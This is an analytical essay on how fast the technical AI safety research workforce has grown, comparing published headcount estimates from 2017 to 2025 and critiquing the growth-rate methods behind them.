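# How fast the technical AI safety workforce has grown, compared with molecular biology, early computer science and quantum information

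## What is being counted, and how is growth measured?

Technical AI safety research is machine-learning or conceptual research meant to make advanced AI systems safe. Much of it is experiments on existing models. Researchers trace the computations inside a neural network to learn how it arrives at an answer (interpretability), or test whether a model deceives its operators or helps with an attack (evaluations). Others work on conceptual problems, such as how a person could check the work of a system that knows more than they do. Policy, governance and advocacy don't count as technical research, even when the same organisation does them all. In the best-known count for 2025, the technical field has about 600 full-time researchers, and the total passes 1,000 only when policy and governance staff are included.

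When AI safety was a much smaller field, Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) examined the early years of bioethics, cryonics and several other fields for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often worked, but that fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate building and how much from outside events. His conclusions were impressions from published histories, whereas comparing growth rates first requires some agreement on units.

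### Heads and hours

A headcount is a number of people. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook on research statistics from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contains the internationally recognised rules for both. It defines a person's FTE as the hours they actually spend on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the hours people conventionally work in that period. No one can count as more than one FTE in a year, even with overtime, so total FTE can never exceed the headcount.

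The OECD asks for both headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) because each misleads on its own. Counting only people whose main job is research leaves out a professor who spends two days a week on it, while counting everyone who does any research overstates the effort. A field with ten full-time researchers and eight professors who each give it a quarter of their time has a headcount of 18 but an FTE of 12. If the professors raise their share to half, FTE grows by 17% while headcount stays the same. A young field probably has many part-time researchers, since few jobs are dedicated to it yet.

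The count also depends on the period it covers. Statisticians can count the people working on a given day, which the OECD prefers, take an average over the year, or count everyone who worked in the field at any time during the year. If a field has 100 posts, and 30 people leave and are replaced during the year, the first method gives 100 and the last gives 130. Adding up counts from different institutions also counts a researcher with posts at two of them twice, so the OECD suggests reading such a total as the number of jobs, not people.

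The OECD counts doctoral students who do research as researchers, and in a small field this choice can affect the total more than any other. Muehlhauser reports that the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, an early bioethics centre founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. It therefore had between 20 and 75 researchers, depending on how many of the students are counted. Disagreements over who counts as an AI safety researcher are much wider than those among national statistical offices, which have the OECD's manual to guide them but still differ on smaller points. Eurostat (2026), the statistical office of the European Union, warns that some countries include outside contributors in their headcounts while others include only employees.

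### Stock and flow

The stock of researchers is the number at work on a given date. The flow is the number who enter or leave over a period. They fit together simply:

stock next year = stock this year + entrants − leavers

If 150 people join a field of 500 and 50 leave during a year, the field grows by 20%, to 600. Counting only the people who joined would give a growth rate of 30%.

The number of people entering a field is easily mistaken for its growth, because training programmes announce their cohorts and universities publish the number of doctorates they award, whereas hardly anyone announces departures. Enrolment is an even less direct measure of the number of working researchers, since it indicates future supply. Eurostat's *R&D personnel* (2026) estimates that the EU had 721,000 doctoral students in 2023, but cautions that this is neither the number of new graduates nor the number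 of graduates in the labour market.

A flow and a stock can also grow at different rates in the same year. If a field of 500 gains a net 100 people every year, the flow is constant, while the stock grows by 20% in the first year and 17% in the second. If entrants double from 50 to 100 a year while 50 people leave each year, a field of 500 goes from no growth to 10% growth. A doubling in the number of people joining is therefore weak evidence about the size of the field.

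### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth in science usually works like compound interest: each year's increase is a percentage of a total that already includes the earlier increases. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, give the simplest case. At 10% a year, 100 publications become 110 after one year and 121 after two. For a count that goes from N₀ to N₁ in t years, the annual growth rate g and the doubling time are

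g = (N₁ / N₀)^(1/t) − 1

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 14% a year doubles a field in 5.3 years, 21% in 3.6 years and 28% in 2.8 years. (All three rates come from published estimates for AI safety, the first for organisations and the other two for researchers.) For comparison, Bornmann and colleagues put the growth of the whole scientific literature at 4.10% a year over the history of modern science, which doubles it in 17.3 years.

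A field that grows from 100 to 600 people in nine years has a compound growth rate of 22% a year. Dividing the total rise of 500% by nine gives about 56% a year, which is wrong because it ignores compounding.

The two-date formula ignores everything between the dates. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) instead fits a curve of the form y = y₀ × e^(bt) to every year in the series. The growth rate is then e^b − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. A fitted curve depends less on any single figure, which helps if the figures for the middle years are real observations. If somebody filled them in later by assumption, the curve mostly reflects that assumption. A single curve can also fit well even if the growth rate changed over the period. In the 2020 study, a model with five periods, each with its own rate, fitted the history of scientific publishing best.

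In a young field, the starting figure is the least reliable part of a growth estimate. Few people count a field when it has 50 members, so the early number tends to be a guess made later. The table shows how that guess changes the calculated growth of a field that reaches 600 people after nine years.

| People at the start | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 50 | 32% | 2.5 years |
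| 100 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 150 | 17% | 4.5 years |

The first and third rows differ only by 70 people in the starting count, but this changes the doubling time from 3.5 years to 2.1. Errors in the final count matter much less. With a starting count of 100, increasing the final count from 600 to 650 raises the annual growth rate from 22% to 23%, while reducing the starting count by 50 raises it to 32%. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two counts, so an error's effect depends on its size relative to the count it is in, and early counts are small.

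### Why small fields grow fast, and why they slow down

High percentage growth in a field's early years is partly a result of its small size, and one grant or one new company can produce it. Five hires enlarge a field of ten people by 50% but a field of 600 by less than 1%. A field that starts with 50 people and adds 50 every year grows by 100% in its first year, 50% in its second and 10% in its tenth.

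Large workforces seem to grow slowly for the same reason. Eurostat reports that the number of researchers in the EU rose by 47.3% between 2014 and 2024, from 1.50 million to 2.21 million full-time equivalents, or 3.9% a year. (One line in the same Eurostat article gives 2.15 million for 2024, which would lower the annual rate by about 0.3 percentage points.) To grow by 21% in a year, a field of 600 people needs a net gain of 126, while the EU would need about 464,000 more researchers, several times what it adds in a typical year.

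A large workforce can still grow quickly. China had 3.01 million researchers in 2023, more than double the number ten years earlier, which means growth averaged at least 7.2% a year. A growth rate is most informative when compared with that of another field or workforce of similar size.

Exponential growth also makes rising demands on recruitment. At 21% a year, the field of 600 has about 4,000 people after ten years and must then find nearly 850 more in a single year, net of everyone who leaves. Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring the growth of science, argued in 1963 that such a curve has to bend because people and money are limited. Growth starts out exponential, the percentage rate declines as the total nears a ceiling, and the whole curve has the shape of an S. The standard formula for this, the logistic curve, is

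growth rate = r × (1 − N / K)

where r is the rate at the very beginning, N the present size and K the ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,000 people, a field of 100 still grows at 95% of its initial rate, and a field of 1,000 at half of it. The early part of an S-curve is therefore nearly impossible to tell from an exponential, which is awkward for anyone who wants to extrapolate from it.

Price expected science as a whole to stop growing, but it hasn't. In *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) estimate that mainstream journals in science, technology and medicine publish about 3.5 million papers a year, and that the number is rising. They attribute this growth to more collaboration between universities and to the worldwide spread of universities, which kept enlarging the pool of people and resources that Price had treated as limited. Science could expand into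 new countries and institutions, but a single field mostly can't grow this way because neighbouring fields draw on the same graduates and grants. A slowdown still seems the safer expectation for any one field, though Price's experience is a reason to be cautious about predicting when it will come.

### Measures for fields without a census

Most fields never had anyone counting their researchers year by year, so historians and statisticians use substitutes:

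- **Authors.** The number of different people who publish in the field in a year is the nearest thing to a headcount. It misses researchers who publish nothing that year and includes visitors who write one paper and go home.
- **Papers.** These are the easiest to count over long periods, and they measure output.
- **Doctorates.** A doctorate marks an entry into the field, so this is a flow. It also lags, because the student chose the subject several years earlier.
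- **Society members.** A membership list can come close to a census, but it begins only when someone founds the society, and it may include people who joined for the journal or the annual meeting.

Different measures of the same field can grow at different rates. Baker and colleagues track several institutional measures of science from 1900 to 2020. Over that period, the number of mainstream journals rose from 92 to about 9,500, or 3.9% a year. The number of universities and colleges that publish research rose from 130 to about 41,000, or 4.9% a year. The number of countries that publish research rose from 26 to 220, or 1.8% a year, and there are few left to add.

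The number of papers and the number of people also grow at different rates. According to Baker and colleagues, the average collaborative paper had two or three co-authors in 1980 and six in 2010. The number of names on such papers therefore grew two or three times as much as the number of papers. This doesn't tell us the number of people, because one person can sign several papers a year. The more papers each person signs, the more counting names overstates the workforce.

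Cumulative totals can also mislead. Bornmann and colleagues measure growth in the cumulative number of publications, so if 1,000 papers already exist and 100 more appear this year, they count 1,100. This is reasonable over centuries, but in a young field the total can grow quickly even when yearly output is flat. A field that publishes 100 papers every year has 500 after five years and 600 after six, a rise of 20%. A cumulative count of authors also includes everyone who has left the field.

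The widest gap comes from Bornmann and Mutz, who measured the growth of science in two ways. Papers in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, grew by about 3% a year between 1980 and 2012, doubling roughly every 24 years. Bornmann and Mutz also counted the works those papers cite by year of publication. By that count, the literature grew by about 8% a year from between the world wars to the start of this century, doubling about every nine years. The two figures needn't agree, because the periods differ and the index covers only part of what scientists publish. But Bornmann and Mutz also think the second figure is too high, because scientists cite old work less than new work. Counting cited works therefore understates the size of the early literature and overstates growth since then. The same bias can affect estimates for any field whose past is reconstructed from present records.

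## How many technical AI safety researchers have the published estimates found?

No statistical office counts AI safety researchers. The published figures come from a handful of people, most of whom posted them on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, two discussion sites popular in the field. Taken at face value, the figures range from about 30 people in 2017 to about 600 in 2025. Many are one-line guesses, and only a few have a written method.

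### Guesses and partial counts, 2017 to 2022

In 2022 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote on Twitter that the field had about ten groups of about ten researchers each, up from about 30 people in 2017. He later commented that the thread was off the top of his head and missed the last year of growth. By then he had settled on 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) collects the figures from Todd's thread and most of the other early estimates.

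In September 2018 a LessWrong user counted 37 researchers plus the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For 2020, McAleese cites a Vox article for a figure of about 50 people worldwide. The two figures probably follow different rules about whom to count, so they are weak evidence that the field hardly grew in those two years.

Hogarth and Benaich (2021) counted fewer than 100 researchers working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with giving powerful AI systems the goals people intend, at seven leading organisations, including both companies and academic labs. Their slides, part of the two technology investors' annual *State of AI Report*, excluded safety work on nearer-term problems and gave no estimate for the rest of the world. McAleese cites a presentation, almost certainly these slides, for the claim that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on technical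 alignment in 2021, without limiting it to the seven organisations. Hogarth and Benaich also put the number of full-time safety researchers at the major AI labs below 50, and they list several newer groups separately, among them Redwood Research with ten people. The worldwide total for 2021 was therefore probably higher than the seven-organisation figure, though nobody seems to have counted it.

McAleese's list also includes a much larger number for 2021, when 450 of about 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement worked on AI safety. The 450 presumably include people in policy, operations and community building, so this number doesn't conflict with the figure of 100.

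By 2022 the quick estimates had reached 100 to 200 researchers. That range appears in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, very likely the post that McAleese cites for it. Another essay from the same period gives about 150 and says the number was "more like five" ten years earlier. Both estimates appear in arguments that the field needs far more people, and neither comes from an attempt at a census.

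*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, October 2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, compared with fewer than 100 in the previous report. The earlier number covered only long-term alignment research at seven organisations, so the two do not show a tripling in a year. The new number is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's 2022 count, which has only 55 people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined. McAleese's total for the whole world was about 300, and his post was public by 7 October, four days before the report launched, so Benaich and Hogarth may have applied his worldwide figure to the large labs. They gave no basis for the number in their launch announcement.

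### McAleese's count for 2022

McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which leaves out topics such as bias and the safety of self-driving cars. His "researchers" include research engineers and analysts as well as scientists. He counted in full-time equivalents.

The method is what he calls an organisational estimate. He listed 21 companies, non-profits and academic groups, guessed how many people at each worked on technical safety, and added a row for everyone else. Each row has a central estimate, a 95% interval and a note of his confidence. He ranked his sources from most to least reliable:

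1. web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers
2. answers from people who work there
3. authors of posts and papers, gathered from the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion of alignment), DeepMind and OpenAI
4. LinkedIn's figures for employees

The rows add up to 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and McAleese rounded the total to 300. A second table gives 86 people in non-technical work, with a range of 41 to 203. He was more confident in the technical number, partly because technical research is easier to define and he spent more time on it, but he still suggested 100 as a conservative order of magnitude for the field.

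The ends of the 99 to 558 range are the sums of the rows' lower and upper bounds. The true total would be at either end only if McAleese had erred in the same direction on every row. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the same row intervals would give a range of roughly 200 to 375. But some errors are surely shared, since a reader with a stricter definition of safety research would lower nearly every row. The range that assumes independence is therefore too narrow, and the published one is probably too wide.

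The largest row is "Other", with 80 people and an interval from 15 to 150. It covers independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students working on safety. It makes up 29% of the total, which would be 197 without it. McAleese first used the number of authors on the Alignment Forum, but a commenter pointed out that he was counting many of the leading authors twice because they worked at organisations already on his list. He then counted only people who had posted there in roughly the previous six months and belonged to none of the listed organisations. This is better than the raw count, but it still misses people who never post on the forum and counts a student or summer participant as a full researcher.

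McAleese also changed other estimates as readers wrote in, lowering the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley from 30 to 25 and MIRI from 15 to 10. But a second table in the post, which he used to study growth, still has the old numbers for Berkeley and MIRI and 50 people for the Alignment Forum, and its rows add up to only 237.

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey of research agendas from about the same time, can be used to partly check McAleese's estimates. It gives 20 to 25 full-time equivalents for DeepMind's alignment teams, close to his 20. For the Fund for Alignment Research, it gives 4 people and he gives 10. For Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he gives 10 people, while the survey gives about 3 in the one technical group it describes and perhaps 20 in the whole institute. His figures for individual organizations can therefore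 be off by a factor of two or more, even when he marked his confidence as high, as he did for the Fund.

### 80,000 Hours and the figure of 400

80,000 Hours first estimated in 2022 that about 300 people worked in the whole field, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. Unlike McAleese's 300, this figure includes governance and strategy. About two thirds of them, or 200 people, did technical work. In December 2022 the charity raised its total to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000, and it explained the new figure on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Three quarters of the 400, or about 300 people, did technical work. The charity presented the increase as an improved estimate and didn't claim that the field had grown.

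The figure of 400 is an average of three estimates. The first starts from AI Watch, a public database of people and organisations in AI safety. The second adapts an estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech. Leech's estimate includes a share of academic computer science, and the adapted version adds relevant academic work in other fields. The third is McAleese's count with minor changes to the categories.

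| Starting point | Technical FTE | 90% interval | Governance and strategy FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 |
| Leech, adapted | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 |
| McAleese (2022), adapted | 267 | 110–552 | 81 |

80,000 Hours combined them with a geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. For the technical column this gives

(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312

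and for governance and strategy about 107. The sum is 419, which the charity reported as about 400.

The inputs to this average differ widely. The estimate that includes academia is three times the one from the database, and dropping it would lower the technical result from 312 to about 229. The lower number is preferable if few academics do relevant work. The database can also list one person under several organisations. Benjamin Mann, for example, appears under Anthropic, MIRI and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that its estimate could be too high because of double counting and people who had left the field, or too low because of missing organisations. The charity spent about two days on the estimate and thought further work was unlikely to change anyone's decisions. That view is reasonable if the question is whether the field is small, but less helpful for measuring growth.

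### The 2025 count, and why "over a thousand" is misleading

McAleese repeated his estimate in September 2025. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active, with 604 active full-time equivalents. A separate list for policy, governance and advocacy has about 500 full-time equivalents.

**The claim that over a thousand people work on AI safety comes from adding these two groups.** The non-technical estimate is the less reliable of the two. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of advanced AI. He expected similar overcounting at other organisations with a broad remit. McAleese agreed that he may have overestimated in some cases.

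He found organisations with Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites. He checked each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications before making what he calls an "intuitive guess" of its headcount. Unlike in 2022, he gave no ranges. The first version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* listed 620 active technical staff, but it included Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader noticed the duplicate, and the corrected list has one entry of 30.

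Six organisations account for 210 of the 604: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluation group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). More than half of the active organisations have five people or fewer, so the total is sensitive to a few large guesses, some of which look low. The total includes 90 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta combined, but one commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese replied that he had tried to include only teams working full-time on safety or interpretability, and that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly.

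The most serious objection came from an academic who works on technical safety. He argued that McAleese had measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and that many people do safety research at institutions that don't describe themselves that way. He suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of someone who divides their time between testing language models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods, who wouldn't appear in his count. The academic also noted that some employees of safety organisations don't work on safety, but he expected the missing people to outnumber them. That seems right, although 78 of the 604 people counted belong to four organisations that largely train or host other researchers (Apart Research, MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety), and it is unclear how many of those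 78 do research themselves.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen between his two posts. The commenter inferred that McAleese was still missing many people and that the current total should be 50 to 100% higher, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But McAleese had also changed how he reconstructed past years, which raised the old figures even for organisations he already knew about. This weakens the inference, though his total is probably still an undercount.

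The 2022 and 2025 totals also cover somewhat different groups of people. The new list has no "Other" row and lists only two people individually, but it adds AI security companies and work on misuse. The increase from 277 to 604 therefore reflects both new researchers and changes in what McAleese counted.

### The estimates side by side

The estimates in the table are for technical researchers. Where a source gives only a total for the whole field, the estimate column shows the technical share, but the range is for the total.

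| Year | Estimate | Source | Method | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | Todd | memory, five years later | none |
| 2018 | 37 plus MIRI's staff | LessWrong user | count of researchers | none |
| 2020 | about 50 | Vox | figure in an article | none |
| 2021 | under 100 | Hogarth and Benaich | own research at seven organisations | none |
| 2022 | about 100 | Todd | ten groups of ten | none |
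| 2022 | 100–200 | *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* | figure in a post | as given |
| 2022 | about 150 | essay | figure in a post | none |
| 2022 | about 200 | 80,000 Hours | AI Watch data | 100–1,500 (whole field) |
| 2022 | 277 | McAleese (2022) | organisational count | 99–558 |
| 2022 | 300 at large labs | Benaich and Hogarth | no basis given | none |
| January 2023 | about 300 | 80,000 Hours | average of three estimates | 200–1,000 (whole field) |
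| 2025 | 604 | McAleese (2025) | organisational count | none |

The estimates draw on one another, so the apparent agreement among several of these sources on about 300 for 2022 is weak confirmation. McAleese checked his result against earlier figures, including the one from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours then used his count as a third of its own estimate, and both of its totals used AI Watch data. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a widely read post of March 2023, took the 300 from "a recent post" and called it plausible "if we're counting generously". The same passage puts about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, while McAleese put the number of safety researchers at the company at 20. When the size of the field came up again on the Effective Altruism Forum about a year later, McAleese answered by projecting his 2022 total forward with his own growth model.

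The three estimates that 80,000 Hours averaged are closer to an independent comparison, and they range from 196 to 580. "Between 200 and 600" is therefore a fairer summary of what was known about 2022 than "about 300". The only narrow count for 2025 is by the same person as the 2022 count and uses much the same method.

### Estimates from 2026

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson used a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies to suggest that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people at most, but it leaves out the non-profits, universities and government institutes that make up most of McAleese's list.

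A review of AI safety hiring, based on posts and documents collected in late April 2026, found no reliable headcount estimate for 2026. Its author asked for one covering all kinds of institutions and roles, and cited the 80,000 Hours figure from 2023 as the latest high-quality estimate. No newer headcount seems to have appeared by October 2026.

Anyone making a new count would have to decide what work to include, and some people in the field would include very little. Nguyen and Barnett, in *PSA*, argue that most of the AI safety community doesn't work on alignment itself. They classify evaluations, risk assessment and control (limiting the harm that a misaligned system could do) as indirect work. That leaves the Alignment Research Center, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and scattered researchers at universities or working alone. They give no total, but McAleese's 2025 count lists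 four people at the Alignment Research Center.

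## How fast has the workforce grown, and how reliable is the rate?

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28% a year since 2000, and the number of organisations by 14%. His later count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, covers the years from 2010 and gives 21% a year for researchers and 24% for organisations. Between the two estimates, the doubling time rose from 2.8 to 3.6 years for researchers and fell from 5.3 to 3.2 years for organisations.

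The field's history can't easily explain such a change, because the two periods share 12 years. The main cause is probably that McAleese filled in the years for which he had no count differently each time.

### Growth between pairs of counts

A cruder method avoids the gaps altogether. It takes two published figures and applies the two-date formula to them.

| Start | End | Annual growth | Doubling time |
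|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 2017 (Todd) | 100 in 2022 (Todd) | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 30 in 2017 (Todd) | 300 in 2022 (McAleese) | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 30 in 2017 (Todd) | 604 in 2025 (McAleese) | 46% | 1.8 years |
| 300 in 2022 (McAleese) | 600 in 2025 (McAleese) | 26% | 3.0 years |

All of these rates are calculated from rough estimates, and the 58% and 46% rates also mix methods, since they compare Todd's recollection with McAleese's organisational count. Todd's own two figures give only 27% a year. He later accepted about 300 for 2022, three times his first figure, but doesn't seem to have revisited his 2017 figure of 30, which may well be too low for the same reason. If there were 60 people in 2017, growth to 300 in 2022 would be 38% a year.

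McAleese's own two counts are the better pair to compare because his method hardly changed between them, but the growth rate still depends on rounding. His unrounded counts of 277 and 604 give growth of 30% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years.

### How back-projection works

Back-projection reconstructs a field's past size from its present organisations. McAleese's version has five steps:

1. List the organisations and the year each one started.
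2. Estimate the present staff of each.
3. Choose a rule for how an organisation got from its first day to its present size.
4. Apply the rule to every organisation and add up the staff for each past year.
5. Fit an exponential curve to the yearly totals.

Only the first two steps use information about the organisations. The rule in step 3 is an assumption, and it can affect the estimated growth rate more than anything else. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown linearly from zero to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that each had been its present size in every year since it started.

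The table compares the total size of an invented field under each rule. The field has three organisations, which started in 2010, 2016 and 2022 and have 30, 20 and 50 staff in 2025. The straight line starts from one person.

| Rule | 2010 | 2016 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant size | 30 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Straight line from one person | 1 | 14 | 39 | 100 |

Under the straight-line rule, the oldest organisation was six fifteenths of the way from 1 person to 30 in 2016, so it had 12.6 people. The second had just started and had one person, which brings the total to about 14. On this estimate, the field grew 25% a year from 2016 to 2025, doubling every 3.1 years. If we instead assume that each organisation's size was constant, the same organisations, dates and present staff give growth of 8% a year and a doubling time of nine years.

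The constant-size rule also assigns all growth to the years when organisations start. Under this rule, the invented field doubles in 2022 and then stays the same size, whereas under the straight-line rule it more than doubles after 2022. This helps explain why McAleese's two rates changed places. In the 2025 model, each organisation adds researchers only when it starts, so the number of researchers could grow faster than the number of organisations only if newer organisations were larger than older ones. The 2022 model also counted hiring at existing organisations.

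The effect on the real list is just as large. The 2025 post includes a table of starting years and staff, and adding it up at constant size gives these totals:

| Year | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTE | 50 | 56 | 108 | 154 | 386 | 522 | 604 |

An exponential fitted to the logarithms of all the yearly totals grows by 21% a year, the same as McAleese's published rate. With the straight-line rule from 2022, the same list has only about 26 people in 2016. Growth from 2016 to 2025 is then 42% a year, compared with 21% at constant size, and the doubling time is 2.0 years instead of 3.6.

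In the constant-size totals, growth slows from 50% a year between 2020 and 2023 to 8% a year after that. One reader thought the curve looked S-shaped, which would mean the field was nearing its maximum size. McAleese replied that it was only September 2025, so organisations that would start later in the year were missing. That explains some of the slow growth in 2025, but the constant-size rule probably explains more. It counts all of Anthropic's safety hiring in 2021 and all of the UK AI Security Institute's in 2023, which leaves little growth to record in 2024 and 2025.

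### The dispute over 2015 and 2016

A reader who had been in the field in 2015 objected to the 2025 model's figure of roughly 50 people for that year. He remembered at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and blamed the constant-size rule, under which Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010. He suggested that linear growth from one person, which is nearly the rule he had used in 2022, might be more realistic, although it would be wrong for an organisation that hires quickly and then levels off.

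A more basic problem is that DeepMind's entry starts in 2010, while a Google DeepMind recruitment post from February 2025 dates its AGI safety team to 2016. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Moving the 30 researchers from 2010 to 2016 cuts the total for 2015 from 56 to 26, in line with the reader's memory. It also raises the fitted growth rate from 21% to 31% a year and shortens the doubling time from 3.6 years to 2.6. The effect is this large because the fit is to logarithms, which gives 2010 as much weight as 2025. A fit to the raw totals would change much less.

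Other figures also suggest that the constant-size model overestimates the field's past size. The model gives 110 people for 2017, whereas Todd remembered about 30, and 134 for 2018, whereas a LessWrong user counted 37 plus MIRI's staff. Both sources may have counted more strictly. The comparison for 2022 is fairer because both figures are McAleese's. He counted 277 people that year, and his later model gives 386.

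The 2022 model gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 model gives more than 100. The reader who inferred an undercount of 50 to 100% from McAleese's upward revisions cited this increase. Either the longer list or the new rule could have caused it. To separate their effects, the table shows the number of researchers in 2016 under each combination of list and rule.

| Rule | 2022 list | 2025 list |
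|---|---|---|
| Straight line from zero | 25 | 26 |
| Constant size | 110 | 108 |

Nearly all of the increase for 2016 came from the change of rule, and almost none from the longer list. The reader's inference doesn't follow from the figures he cited, though a weaker version holds for later years.

### The same organisations three years apart

McAleese's two lists also allow a comparison that needs no rule about past growth. The 604 researchers in the 2025 list fall into three groups:

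- 223 work at organisations that were already on the 2022 list.
- 143 work at organisations, or independently, that according to the 2025 list started by 2022 but were missing from the earlier one.
- 238 work at organisations that have started since.

The organisations on the 2022 list had 197 people then, excluding the "Other" row, so they have grown by only about 4% a year. Anthropic went from 15 people to 40 and Apart Research from 4 to 30, while most of the rest changed little or shrank. By this comparison, the field has grown mainly through new organisations.

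We don't know how many of the 143 were already working in 2022. If all of them were, the comparable figure for 2022 is 340, and the field has grown by 21% a year, doubling every 3.6 years. If none were, the figure is 197, and the field has grown by 45% a year, doubling every 1.9 years. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between.

If all 143 people were working in 2022, McAleese's count of 277 missed about half as many people as it included. The real gap was probably smaller, because his "Other" row already covered some of them and the new list has a wider scope. For example, the new list counts part of the forecasting group Epoch AI as technical, while in 2022 he classed the whole group as non-technical. The 2025 list may well have a similar gap, but this would distort the growth rate only if the gap were a different share of the total than in 2022.

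### Testing the 2022 model

McAleese checked his old model against the new count. It predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he found. The model's growth rate of 28% a year was more accurate than this suggests. Its curve passes through roughly 230 people in 2022, below the 277 he had counted, partly because he fitted it to a table that added up to 237. Starting from 277, the same growth rate gives 581 by 2025, which is 4% short.

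The 2025 count includes organisations that the earlier list missed, so it isn't a clean test of the prediction. Without the 143 people at those organisations, the total is 461, slightly below the prediction. The result is consistent with growth of around 28% a year between 2022 and 2025, but it gives no support to the same rate for 2000 to 2022, when the figures were mostly reconstructed.

### Closures and shrinking teams

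Estimating the past size of the workforce from a present-day list tends to leave out organisations that no longer exist. The 2025 list records only three closures, all in 2024: MIRI's technical work, the Future of Humanity Institute, and an alignment group at New York University. Together they had 25 people. Three closures in 25 years seems low for a field of small non-profits and university groups. Encultured AI, a two-person company on the 2022 list, is missing from the 2025 list.

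Leaving closed groups off the list makes the past workforce look too small and its growth too fast. Assuming constant size causes the opposite error. For example, adding a missing ten-person group that was active in 2016 would lower the growth rate from 2016 to 2025 from 21% to 20% if sizes are held constant. Under the straight-line rule, the rate would fall further, from 42% to 37%, because the starting total is smaller.

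Neither rule allows a surviving team to shrink. In McAleese's counts, OpenAI falls from 20 safety researchers to 15 and the Center for AI Safety from 10 to 5. Google DeepMind says the size of OpenAI's safety team has "varied drastically" and was probably similar to that of its own team before people began to leave OpenAI. But some apparent declines are errors. The Center for Human-Compatible AI drops from 25 to 10 on McAleese's lists, but a researcher there said it had 18 technical staff in 2025.

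### A percentage rate for a straight line

McAleese found that a straight line fitted the number of non-technical staff well from 2010 to 2025. He then described that line as growth of about 30% a year, for both organisations and staff. But a straight line does not have a constant percentage growth rate. On a line from 10 people in 2010 to 500 in 2025, annual growth falls from more than 300% in the first year to 7% in the last.

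The 30% is probably the compound annual growth rate between the first and last years of the series. The only organisation in the non-technical table that dates from 2010 or earlier is DeepMind, with 10 governance staff, and growth from 10 people to 500 in 15 years is 30% a year. Growth from one organisation to 49 over the same period is also 30% a year. The rate for staff therefore depends on DeepMind having ten governance staff in the year it was founded, which is very unlikely. If it had only one, the rate would be 51%.

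### Teams that reported their own growth

A few teams published staff figures or growth rates at the time, so these did not have to be reconstructed later. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, an August 2024 summary of the team's work, reports growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% in 2024 up to that point. The team therefore nearly doubled in about 20 months, a rate of 47% a year. When a reader asked how large the team was, the reply was that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one draws the team's boundaries. The growth figures used one such boundary, and the team expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

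McAleese's figures for DeepMind, 20 people in 2022 and 30 in 2025, imply growth of only 14% a year. His 2025 figure looks too low, because if the team had 20 people at the end of 2022, the growth rates it reported imply 38 by August 2024. Those rates end there, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) gives no new one. It reports that work on the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for severe risks, has spread from the team to many others across Google, so counting only the original team would now miss much of the growth.

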